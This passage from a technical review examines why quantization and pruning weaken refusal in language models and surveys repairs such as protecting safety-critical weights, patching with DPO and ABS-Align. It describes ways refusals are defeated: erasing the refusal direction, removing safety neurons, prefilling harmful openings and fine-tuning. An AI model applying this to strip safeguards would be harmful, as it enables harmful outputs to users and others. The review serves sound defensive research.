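Training software usually also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), more than 99.4 percent of the weights in that copy changed, but fewer than 1 percent of the bfloat16 weights changed between one synchronization and the next. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a single training step changes a bfloat16 weight w only if the step is larger than roughly |w|/256. For a weight of 0.05, that threshold is about 0.0002,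 or 65 times a typical step of 0.000003. Smaller steps can still accumulate in the 32-bit copy until the bfloat16 value changes.

Compression can't remove a change that never reached the 16-bit weights, because that change isn't in the released model. But many changes do reach them. Even in Zhu and colleagues' sparsest case, about 2.5 billion of the model's 30 billion weights had changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes to a typical matrix had more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank, so a few simple patterns couldn't reproduce them. There are enough changed weights for rounding errors to average out, unless refusal depends on only a tiny fraction of them.

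### Cases where rounding undid training

Rounding has nevertheless undone some kinds of late training. Unlearning trains a model to suppress particular knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21 percent of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization. 8-bit quantization made little difference, and at 4 bits GPTQ and AWQ did no better than simple rounding.

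The 83 percent figure appears to use the 4-bit version of the original model as its baseline, and that version had already lost some of the knowledge. Measured against the unquantized original, the published scores average about 23 percent before quantization and 62 percent after, which is still a large recovery. One method lowered a model's score for reciting the Harry Potter books from 99.8 to 0.4. Quantizing that model to 8 bits raised the score only to 0.9, but quantizing it to 4 bits raised it to 66.0, compared with 85.3 for the original model at 4 bits.

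Zhang and colleagues argue that a weight change must exceed the whole gap between two rounded values to survive rounding. This is too strict, because a smaller change still moves some weights to a different rounded value, so the average change should survive. Perhaps the unlearning depended mostly on a few weights, or the rounding errors didn't cancel. The unlearned models do seem to have moved back towards the originals instead of just becoming noisier. In one case, unlearning had also damaged knowledge of news articles that the model was supposed to keep. After 4-bit quantization, its score on that knowledge rose from 34.2 to 47.7, almost equal to the original model's 48.2 at 4 bits.

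Refusal and unlearning both suppress something a model can do, but unlearning methods deliberately make very small changes. If safety training were equally fragile, most 4-bit chat models would stop refusing, but Prasad and Pal found no increase in harmful compliance in seven of the nine they tested.

A closer comparison comes from Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DAQ*. They trained DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, to answer in a distinctive conversational style, then quantized it to 8 bits. They scored style and general ability from 0 to 2. In two of the versions below, they tried several values of the scale that sets the gaps and kept the one that best met a target:

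| Version | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before style training | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| After style training, 16-bit | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| Standard 8-bit rounding | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| 8-bit AWQ | 1.399 | 1.479 |
| 8-bit, scale chosen for the smallest error | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| 8-bit, scale chosen to keep the sign of each training change | 1.718 | 1.380 |

Standard rounding removed about 42 percent of the gain in style and left general ability intact, much as we would expect from the argument about refusal. The version that kept the style had more than twice as much total rounding error as the version that lost almost all of the style. Small errors that cancel the training can evidently do more harm than larger errors in other directions.

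DeepSeek-V3 may be unusually vulnerable because DeepSeek released its weights already rounded to 8 bits. In the worked example, the average change survives rounding because the weights are spread evenly across the gaps between allowed values. If every weight started exactly on an allowed value, a change of 0.001 would be too small to reach the midpoint, 0.0053 away, so rounding would erase the training entirely. This may be why the scale with the smallest error returned the model almost to its original style. Safety training that starts from weights already stored at low precision would face the same danger, but rounding should do less damage in a model whose pretrained weights lie between the allowed values.

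Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found a hint of the same effect in reverse. Storing a model at 4-bit precision after its refusal had been deliberately removed partly restored a measure of how well it recognized danger, perhaps because rounding erased some of the edit, but the share of harmful answers hardly changed.

Experiments have shown that rounding can reverse unlearning and a learned style, but we only infer that it reverses refusal in the same way. Kadadekar found extra rounding error in safety-associated neurons, but this doesn't settle the matter because copies that still refused had it too. A direct test would give several copies of a model the same refusal training with different sizes of weight change, then quantize them all. If the copies with the smallest changes kept refusing as well as the others, the explanation would be wrong.

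### A shifted refusal signal

Chhabra and Khalili wanted to know why pruned models seem to lose more refusal than quantized ones. They calculated the refusal direction in each compressed model and compared it with the original's. As in Arditi and colleagues' uncompressed models, a single direction still controlled refusal, but pruning had changed it:

| Model | Compression | Cosine similarity to original | Angle | Same layer and token position? |
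|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.539 | 57° | No |
| | Wanda, refusals | 0.351 | 69° | No |
| | Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | 70° | No |
| | LLM.int8() (quantization) | 0.996 | 5° | Yes |
| | AWQ | 0.996 | 5° | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.902 | 26° | Yes |
| | Wanda, refusals | 0.732 | 43° | No |
| | LLM.int8() (quantization) | 0.990 | 8° | Yes |
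| | AWQ | 0.994 | 6° | Yes |

A shift like this could weaken refusal if the model's later layers still responded to the original direction. If the cosine similarity between the old and new directions were 0.54, a signal of the same strength would then have only 54 percent of its former effect. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the shift explains why pruned models are less safe.

The last column weakens this conclusion. In four of the five pruned models, the most effective direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original, so part of the difference may reflect where the researchers measured the direction. In the only pruned model where the layer and position stayed the same, the similarity was 0.902.

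The size of the shift also doesn't match the loss of refusal. In both models, calibrating with refusals moved the direction further than calibrating with ordinary instructions, yet it led to less harmful compliance on the harder test. A stable direction doesn't guarantee refusal either, since it hardly moved in Kadadekar's quantized models that had stopped refusing. Chhabra and Khalili's quantization was also mild, at 8 bits per weight, because they compressed every model by 50 percent.

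They also proposed a repair called Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD). It edits the output matrices of the attention and MLP layers in one block of the pruned model. If W is one of these matrices and r is the original model's refusal direction, the new matrix is

W + α × r × rᵀ × W,

where α is 0.01 for the MLP matrix and 0.02 for the attention matrix. This multiplies the part of the output that lies along r by 1 + α‖r‖² and leaves the rest alone. The edit also fills in some of the zeros that pruning created, so that block becomes less sparse.

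In Llama 2, AIRD lowered compliance with plain harmful requests from 17 to about 10 percent after refusal-based pruning, from 17 to 14 percent after ordinary Wanda pruning, and from 60 to 48 percent after magnitude pruning. No general test score changed by more than 2 points. The results for Llama 3 are harder to interpret because some percentages are impossible. For example, a model that fulfilled one plain request out of 100 can't have fulfilled 18 percent fewer after the repair.

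AIRD's success doesn't prove that the shift caused the lost refusals, because strengthening the refusal signal would probably make an unpruned model refuse more too. Chhabra and Khalili also didn't check whether the repaired models refused harmless requests more often.

To examine the content of the signal, Prosvirnin and colleagues identified the words that each model's activations favoured just before it began its answer. They compared 313 dangerous prompts with 320 harmless ones that contained alarming words. Their recognition score is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt produces more danger-related words than a randomly chosen harmless one. Quantization to 8 bits hardly affected this score. At 4 bits, it fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B but by less than 0.01 in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

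A similar score for words associated with compliance moved towards the dangerous prompts by 0.04 to 0.05 in all three Qwen models. Prosvirnin and colleagues call this tendency the main vulnerability of quantized models. But at 4 bits, the share of harmful answers fell slightly in two of the models, from 20.4 to 18.8 percent and from 6.7 to 5.4 percent, and stayed at 4.8 percent in the third. Compression can therefore shift an internal signal without changing what a model does, presumably because the shift is too small to reverse the model's decision.

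A better test of this explanation would compare refusal directions before and after compression at the same layer and position, then restore the original signal at its original strength. If refusal didn't return, the shift in direction would be only a side effect of compression.

### The first words of an answer

Refusal may also be fragile because it depends heavily on how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave safety-trained models 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

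The researchers then supplied such openings to pretrained models that had received no safety training and let them continue. The table shows the share of harmful answers:

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, pretrained | Gemma 7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A pretrained model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can make the model appear safe by changing little more than the opening of its answers. Qi and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained and pretrained models throughout harmful answers. The probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than later. When the beginning of a harmful answer was already written, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful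 compliance rose from near zero to more than 50 percent.

They call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training examples. People rarely write examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom begins a harmful answer, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

Compression could affect refusal more than other abilities because changing the first token of a response can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. In other tasks, one odd token rarely ruins a 300-token answer. Perplexity averages over every token, so a different first token would hardly change it.

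The effect depends on the margin. Suppose a model must open with either a refusal word or a compliance word, and F is the difference between their scores. The probability of refusal is then

1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ).

If F is 8, the model refuses more than 99.9 percent of the time, and a compression error that lowers F by 3 still leaves the rate above 99 percent. If F is 2, the same error cuts the refusal rate from 88 to 27 percent.

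However, shallow refusal may still have a wide margin, because safety training changed the first few tokens most, and that is where the model decides whether to refuse. Qi and colleagues didn't measure how their models responded to compression. The evidence for thin margins is indirect. For example, Prasad and Pal saw the clearest damage in the model with the weakest safety to begin with, and Kadadekar's models varied their opening words more as they lost refusals.

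Newer models may also depend less on how their responses begin, since Qwen3-4B still did not help with most harmful requests after Liu and colleagues disrupted its standard refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs that a model recognizes harm become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, even though the model may keep writing.

Developers can also train refusal to extend deeper into a response. Qi and colleagues trained models on responses that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, which made the models more resistant to several jailbreaks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models.

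Researchers could test the role of margins by measuring F for each harmful request in the original model and recording which refusals a compressed copy loses. If thin margins are the cause, the lost refusals should be mainly those with the smallest F. An even spread across all values of F would rule that cause out. To test the role of shallowness, researchers could compress models trained to refuse midway through an answer. If these models lost just as many refusals as models without that training, shallowness would not be the cause.

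## Can a model be compressed without losing its safety training?

Researchers have compressed models with little loss of refusal and restored refusals that compression removed, often in less than two hours on a graphics card. Most tested only models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and few checked whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests more often.

Some remedies change how the weights are compressed, and others repair the model afterwards. Many start by finding the weights that refusal depends on, so their results are also evidence about whether refusal is concentrated in a small share of them.

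### Keeping important weights at 16 bits

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* proposes rounding only the weights that matter less for safety and fairness. The method has five steps:

1. Run 128 examples from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and 128 ordinary instructions through the model.
2. For each set, measure how sensitive the model's prediction error is to each weight. The sensitivity, I, is the average squared gradient, where the gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes.
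3. Give each weight the safety score I(harmful) − β × I(ordinary), with β set to 1.
4. Calculate a similar score for fairness, using stereotyped sentences, and add the two scores.
5. Keep the top 60 percent of weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

Al Hakim and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. Another language model judged whether each answer was safe, and nonsensical or unrelated answers didn't count as safe. The table shows the share of safe answers:

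| Model | Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| | AWQ with protected weights | 90.3% | 66.1% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| | AWQ with protected weights | 88.6% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
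| Gemma 7B | Original | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 93.4% | 43.9% | 55.8% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| | AWQ with protected weights | 92.5% | 54.5% | 62.4% |

Ordinary 4-bit quantization changed the English results by less than 5 points but often did more damage in Korean and Arabic. GPTQ more than halved Llama's share of safe answers in both languages. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal in different languages depends on partly different neurons. However, some of the decline may come from answers that no longer made sense.

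The protected copies were usually safer than the original models. Keeping a weight at 16 bits only preserves what it already did, so something else must have raised Llama's share of safe answers in Korean from 15 to 66 percent. The subtraction in step 3 may be the cause. It gives the lowest scores to weights that matter more for ordinary instructions than for harmful requests, so the method rounds those weights, which may make the model less inclined to fulfil requests of any kind. The protected models followed instructions about as well as the originals on AlpacaEval, but that test is in English, and the researchers didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests in Korean or Arabic.

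Protecting weights also takes a lot of memory. With 60 percent of the weights at 16 bits and 40 percent at 4 bits, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights would need about 11.2 GB, compared with 8 GB at 8 bits per weight. In the same study, the 8-bit method LLM.int8() stayed within 4 points of the originals in all three languages, so using 8 bits would save more memory and preserve most of the refusals.

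Protecting only 20 percent of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. Llama then complied with 4.8 percent of 939 harmful requests in English, compared with 4.3 percent when 60 percent of the weights were protected and 6.1 percent for the original model. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell from 76.5 to 73.8 percent.

### Protecting channels during pruning

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* adapts a method that chooses, while the model is running, which channels to skip. A channel is a column of a weight matrix that multiplies one input number. Because the choice changes from one batch of prompts to the next, the method saves computation but not storage.

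The researchers recorded how active each channel was on web text, harmless prompts and harmful prompts. When a new batch arrives, the software runs a small sample of it through the next few layers and compares the activity with the stored patterns. If the activity looks more like the pattern for harmful prompts, the software keeps the 30 percent of channels that are most active on those prompts. It fills the remaining places with the channels that score highest on the usual measure of importance, which make up another 40 percent of the channels when the model is pruned by 30 percent.

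At that level, one model refused 57 percent of test prompts, compared with 38 percent under the standard method and 32 percent when the software skipped channels at random. The researchers also measured false acceptance, which is how often a pruned model accepted prompts that it should have refused, taking the unpruned model's behaviour as correct. It fell from 31 to 25 percent in Llama 2 7B Chat and from 17 to 9 percent in Qwen2.5 14B. Even with protection, then, the pruned Llama model wrongly accepted about a quarter of those prompts. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for Llama, 35 and 22 percent.)

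The added refusals seem to have been selective, because accuracy at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones also rose, from 62 to 74 percent in Llama and from 82 to 86 percent in Qwen. But the protection works only when the software recognizes a harmful prompt, and any prompt it misses gets ordinary pruning. A channel that is highly active on harmful prompts also may not support refusal.

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* takes the opposite approach and prunes the weights linked to unsafe output. Removing 3 percent of them in one pass cut a model's usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70, so the researchers removed them in stages. Staged pruning lowered the share of unsafe answers from 24.2 to 4.3 percent in Mistral-Nemo and from 15.8 to 3.8 percent in Mistral-Small. Few studies of remedies report over-refusal, but this one does and describes it as moderate in both models.

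### Adding a safety term to quantization

Quantization methods usually choose their settings to keep the compressed model's output as close as possible to the original's. The experiment with DeepSeek-V3 showed why this can fail, since a small total error can still cancel late training. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, added a second aim, which is to keep the compressed model from drifting back towards its pretrained version. They minimized

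L = D(safe, compressed) − α × D(pretrained, compressed),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two models' next-token probabilities are, and α was 0.75. The first term covers the 500 tokens that the safety-trained model considers most likely. The second covers the 500 tokens on which the safety-trained and pretrained models differ most. When the researchers applied both terms to the whole vocabulary and raised α to 1, perplexity rose above 69,000.

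The method doesn't locate any weights and needs no harmful requests. It uses 128 samples of Wikipedia text to learn how to rotate and rescale the weights before rounding, but it also needs the pretrained version of the model. The researchers rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harder than rounding only the weights. The table shows accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. OSTQuant is the method they built on, without the safety term:

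| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained, 16-bit | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| Pretrained, 16-bit | 50.3 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 36.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| OSTQuant, 4-bit | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| With the safety term, 4-bit | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

GPTQ's low scores reflect a general loss of ability, since it raised Llama 3.1's perplexity from about 7 to 61. The safety term recovered about half of what OSTQuant had lost on Llama 3.1 but added less than a point on the other two models. Part of the gain on Llama 3.1 may be luck, because the researchers compared settings on the same test. As they raised α from 0.1 to 1, Llama's scores were 58.6, 58.7, 58.1, 60.1 and 59.0, with no steady trend.

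A bigger weakness is the use of multiple-choice tests, which can miss weakened refusal. However, Wee and colleagues also measured harmful answers in Qwen2 7B, and their version resisted harmful requests best among the quantized copies. Quantizing Llama 2 7B with their method took about 26 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, only slightly longer than the 22 minutes for OSTQuant, and the finished model ran no more slowly.

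Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, used quantization to repair a different kind of damage. They started with safety-trained models that had lost refusals during further training. For each layer of the original model, they fitted a linear classifier that separates activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. They then quantized the damaged model to 8 bits. For harmless requests, they chose settings that kept each layer's output close to its previous value. For harmful requests, they chose settings that pushed the activations further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original model would refuse.

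In Llama 2 7B Chat, the harmful compliance rate fell from 40.4 to 7.9 percent, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 48.0 to 47.2 percent. In Gemma 2 9B, harmful compliance fell from 67.1 to 4.0 percent, and accuracy from 68.8 to 66.5 percent. The repair took about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on a consumer graphics card. Rounding can therefore strengthen refusal as well as weaken it, depending on how researchers choose the settings. But the researchers took all their harmful requests from AdvBench and didn't report whether the models became more likely to refuse harmless ones.

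### Data used in quantizing

*Q-resafe* assesses quantized models and proposes a repair. The assessment covers AWQ, which rounds a finished model, and three methods that also involve training. AQLM trains the model after compressing it, LLM-QAT trains all the weights to work at low precision, and QLoRA trains small added matrices while leaving the quantized weights fixed.

The researchers trained with ordinary conversations, with a few examples that teach obedience, or with a few harmful answers. The table shows harmful compliance for Llama 2 7B Chat, which fulfilled 0.3 percent of the requests before quantization or further training. The first row is a 16-bit model trained on the same examples:

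| Method | Bits | Ordinary conversations | Obedience examples | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 16 | – | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| AQLM | 8 | 17.1% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| AQLM | 4 | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 8 | 15.1% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 4 | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 8 | 41.7% | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| QLoRA | 4 | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

The data affected harmful compliance far more than the number of bits did. Going from 8 bits to 4 raised it by at most 7 points, while replacing ordinary conversations with either of the other sets raised it by at least 35 points. Much of that increase came from the training itself, since the 16-bit model also lost half or more of its refusals. The test also instructed models to carry out every request, which may be why even the 8-bit copies did badly.

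The best-known figure for AWQ, a harmful compliance rate of 42.4 percent at 4 bits, isn't comparable with those in the table because it comes from a harder test in which the researchers varied how the model chose its words. Under the same settings, the unquantized model's rate was already 25.1 percent. In a separate comparison of bit widths, AWQ's rate was 17.4 percent at 4 bits, about the same as those of AQLM and LLM-QAT after training on ordinary conversations. This similarity undermines the study's conclusion that compressing a finished model does more damage than methods involving further training.

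### Patching a quantized model

The repair in *Q-resafe* uses the original model to teach the quantized copy:

1. Give both models the same prompts. Treat the original's answer as preferred and the copy's answer as rejected.
2. Score each weight by |w × g|, where w is the weight and g is the gradient of the prediction error. Select the highest-scoring share.
3. Train the copy with DPO to favour the preferred answers, changing only the selected weights. Repeat the selection every 1,000 training steps.
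4. Round the changes to low precision and add them to the quantized weights.

The table shows what happened when the researchers patched a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 7B Chat using ordinary conversations as prompts:

| Share of weights updated | Harmful compliance | Computing time (GPU hours) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
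| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The patch worked well, but selecting which weights to update only saved time. Updating every weight gave the best safety and the best answers. The rise to 42.2 percent in the unpatched copy shows the effect of having no patch, though the researchers cite it as proof that selection is critical. Ordinary DPO restored refusal as well as the patch did, but took 3.8 hours instead of 1.2 for a model quantized with QLoRA.

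The patch became less effective at very low precision. At 3 bits, 5.9 percent of harmful requests succeeded, and at 2 bits, 12.4 percent did. The patch was also less effective when the patching data contained harmful answers, with about 14 percent of harmful requests still succeeding.

For AWQ, the researchers skipped the training and kept the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits, much as Al Hakim and colleagues did. Averaged over six ways of choosing words, harmful compliance was 24.6 percent in the original model, 36.4 percent in the ordinary 4-bit copy and 25.0 percent in the protected one. Protection returned refusal to about its original level but no higher, as we would expect if the method only preserved the important weights.

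### Matching the repair to the model

Xu and colleagues developed a method for choosing how to repair a model whose KV cache has lost precision. The method changes stored activations rather than weights, but it shows why the same repair can work in one model and fail in another.

The simplest form of rounding uses one scale for all the channels in a layer. 4-bit storage has 16 levels, so if the widest channel spans 30 units, the gaps between levels are 30/15 = 2 units. A channel that spans only 1 unit then rounds to one or two values and loses nearly all its information. With its own scale, its gaps would be about 0.07 units. Separate scales should therefore preserve refusal if it depends on narrow channels, but they won't help much if it depends on the widest channels, because those already set the size of the gap.

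To find out which case applies, the researchers first round one layer at a time and find the layer whose rounding removes the most refusals. They then calculate

1 − (refusals lost with separate scales)/(refusals lost with one shared scale).

If the loss falls from 40 to 4 percent, the result is 0.9, and finer scales should work. If the result is below 0.3, the researchers keep the worst layers at 16 bits instead. When many layers are involved, they usually combine the two repairs. With this procedure, they chose the right type of repair for all nine main models and for a tenth from another family. The procedure restored up to 97 percent of lost refusals, took about 35 minutes of computing and typically increased memory use by no more than 7 percent.

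### Evidence about concentration

Wei and colleagues' result suggests that refusal depends on 3 percent of a model's weights. If so, protecting it should take little extra memory, since keeping those weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 would average 4.36 bits per weight. Neither study of weight protection reported results for so small a set, and the smallest share that Al Hakim and colleagues protected was 20 percent.

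Protecting a large share of the weights should help even if refusal is spread across all of them. If rounding errors are random and equal in size, protecting any 60 percent of the weights cuts the typical total error to 63 percent (√0.4) of its former value, while protecting any 20 percent cuts it only to 89 percent. To show that particular weights matter, researchers would have to compare the effect of protecting them with that of protecting a random set of the same size.

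In the closest available comparison, Al Hakim and colleagues protected 20 percent of Llama's weights, ranked by either their own score or the one from *Q-resafe*. Their score led to more harmful answers on one set of requests (4.8 versus 3.4 percent) and fewer on another (6.7 versus 9.3 percent). Neither ranking was clearly better, so the exact choice of weights may not matter much at this size.

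The patching results also suggest that refusal depends on a broad set of weights. Updating the top 20 percent of weights recovered about 70 percent of the safety gained by updating all of them. This doesn't directly measure where refusal lies, because training more weights also gives the model more ways to learn. Some remedies work without locating any weights, including Wee and colleagues' safety term, retraining vision-language models that skip layers, and, to a lesser extent, Chhabra and Khalili's strengthening of the refusal direction.

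The studies differ in how far they tested their remedies:

| Remedy | What the method must find | Harmful requests used in testing | Over-refusal | Largest model repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Weights | Different collections from the one used to find the weights | Not reported | 8 billion weights |
| *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* | Channels | New prompts from the same collection | Only as part of overall accuracy | 14 billion |
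| Wee and colleagues | Nothing | Mostly multiple-choice questions | Not reported | 13 billion |
| Tan and colleagues | A boundary in each layer's activations | AdvBench only | Not reported | 9 billion |
| *Q-resafe* | Weights | Mainly AdvBench | Not reported | 7 billion |
| Xu and colleagues | Layers and channels | Several collections | Measured for the damage | 47 billion |

Al Hakim and colleagues give the best evidence that a repair can carry over to unfamiliar requests, since they used AdvBench to find the weights and tested the repair on other collections. The missing figures for over-refusal matter most where a repaired model refuses more than the original did, because it may also be refusing more harmless requests.

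### Testing the compressed file

The evidence supports testing the exact compressed file for safety, even if its developer used one of these remedies. The effects depend on the model, the method, the data and the language, so testing the original model or another 4-bit copy isn't enough. General quality scores aren't enough either, though Kadadekar's screening index can help decide which files to test first.

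The test should use the same software and settings as the finished service. Xu and colleagues note that popular programs for serving models now round the KV cache by default. With one 8-bit format for the cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3 percent of its refusals in vLLM, a widely used serving program. It lost 7.1 percent with another 8-bit format, while the researchers' own simulation of 8-bit rounding had predicted a loss of only 0.2 percent. Someone could therefore test a model file, find it safe and then weaken its refusals by changing a setting.

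A test with too few harmful requests can miss a real drop in refusals. Suppose compression lowers a model's refusal rate from 95 to 90 percent. With 100 requests per version, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so the drop could easily be mistaken for chance. With 500 requests, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and a 5-point drop is clearly distinguishable from chance. Testing both versions on the same requests also shows which ones the original model refused but the compressed model complies with.

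Safety tests of compressed models should include harmless requests too. When Xu and colleagues rounded the KV cache of Yi-1.5-9B to 2 bits, the model refused 85.2 percent of harmless requests, up from 2.0 percent, and fulfilled 54.9 percent of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. Counting all refusals together would have hidden much of this failure.

Someone should also read a sample of the compressed model's answers, because automatic classifiers can score useless text as harmful. In the study by Al Hakim and colleagues, an 8-bit method called SmoothQuant left Gemma 7B producing only invalid or irrelevant text, but classifiers scored every answer as harmful on two tests.

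A compressed model that passes these tests may still be vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Agnihotri and colleagues found that some prompts can defeat a quantized model's refusals but not the original's. The test results also stop applying once someone changes the model again. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that further training weakens refusal substantially more in quantized models than in full-precision ones, so anyone who adapts a compressed model to a new task needs to repeat the tests.

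## Does spreading refusal across more of the network make it sturdier?

Training a model to spread refusal across more of its network makes refusal much harder to weaken by deliberately removing neurons. Diffuse encoding alone therefore can't explain why refusal is fragile. But researchers have tested only one of the three main methods discussed here on ordinary quantization, where it added little to the effect of extra safety training.

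### Three meanings of "spread out"

Refusal can be spread out in at least three senses. Many weights may each contribute a little to a single sum, as in the earlier threshold example. Several mechanisms may each be able to produce a refusal alone, which is called redundancy. Or refusal may share weights with general abilities, such as following instructions and writing sensibly.

Redundancy helps most when damage disables one refusal mechanism but leaves another working. In the threshold example, refusal needed a score of 6 out of 10. Suppose a model has two such mechanisms, each with ten weights, and refuses if either one works. When pruning removes 30 percent of the weights at random, each mechanism fails 15 percent of the time, but both fail only about 2 percent of the time (0.15²). With 10,000 weights in each mechanism, the second one hardly helps, because both fail when about 40 percent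 of the weights are removed.

A second mechanism helps much more if the two scores add together. The total is then 20 while refusal still needs only 6, and because of this wider margin, pruning must remove 70 percent of the weights to prevent refusal.

Overlap should also protect refusal because compression methods try to preserve general ability, and so should preserve the weights that refusal shares with it. The two would then tend to fail together, contrary to the claim that refusal fails first.

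### Training with the safety neurons switched off

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko call their method ABS-Align, short for Addition by Subtraction. It forces a model to learn to refuse without the neurons it originally relied on:

1. Find the MLP neurons whose activity differs most between harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones, and rank them.
2. Freeze these neurons so that training can't change them, and switch off the highest-ranked fifth.
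3. Train the rest of the model with DPO to prefer safe answers.
4. Every 200 training steps, switch off the next fifth, until all of them are off.
5. When training ends, switch them all back on.

For each pair of answers, DPO minimizes

−ln σ(β × (Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected))),

where Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β controls the strength of the preference. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of answers from a safety collection and 1,000 harmless prompts, including 150 that only sounded harmful.

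They then searched each retrained model for its current safety neurons and removed those. In a separate test, they erased the refusal direction. The table gives the average harmfulness of answers to 313 requests, where 0 means no useful harmful content and 1 is the maximum. For neuron removal, it uses the most harmful answer from five rounds:

| Model | Neurons removed: original | Neurons removed: ABS-Align | Direction erased: original | Direction erased: ABS-Align | Over-refusal: original | Over-refusal: ABS-Align |
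|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 2% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 3% | 1% |

Even after three times as many rounds of removal, the retrained models scored only 0.25 to 0.39. They lost little ability. Their scores on a broad knowledge test changed by between −3.2 and +0.7 points, and their truthfulness test scores rose by 9 to 14 points. Over-refusal hardly changed, although the 100 harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the 150 used in training.

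In Gemma, retraining with the safety neurons switched off lowered the score after neuron removal from 0.71 to 0.23. The same training with no neurons switched off lowered it to 0.52, so extra safety training alone produced about 40 percent of the improvement. Switching off random neurons gave 0.50. If every neuron had contributed equally to refusal, switching off random neurons should have worked as well as switching off the safety neurons, so the result supports the view that Gemma's refusal was concentrated before retraining.

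The gradual schedule also mattered. When the researchers switched off all the safety neurons at the start, the score fell only to 0.38.

ABS-Align also made the models refuse more often when a harmful request was reworded or disguised, reducing average compliance with such requests by 20 to 42 percentage points. Refusal may therefore have become stronger as well as more widely spread. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko didn't measure how widely it was spread after training, and they tested ABS-Align only against deliberate attempts to defeat refusal, not against quantization or ordinary pruning.

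### Many neurons, one direction

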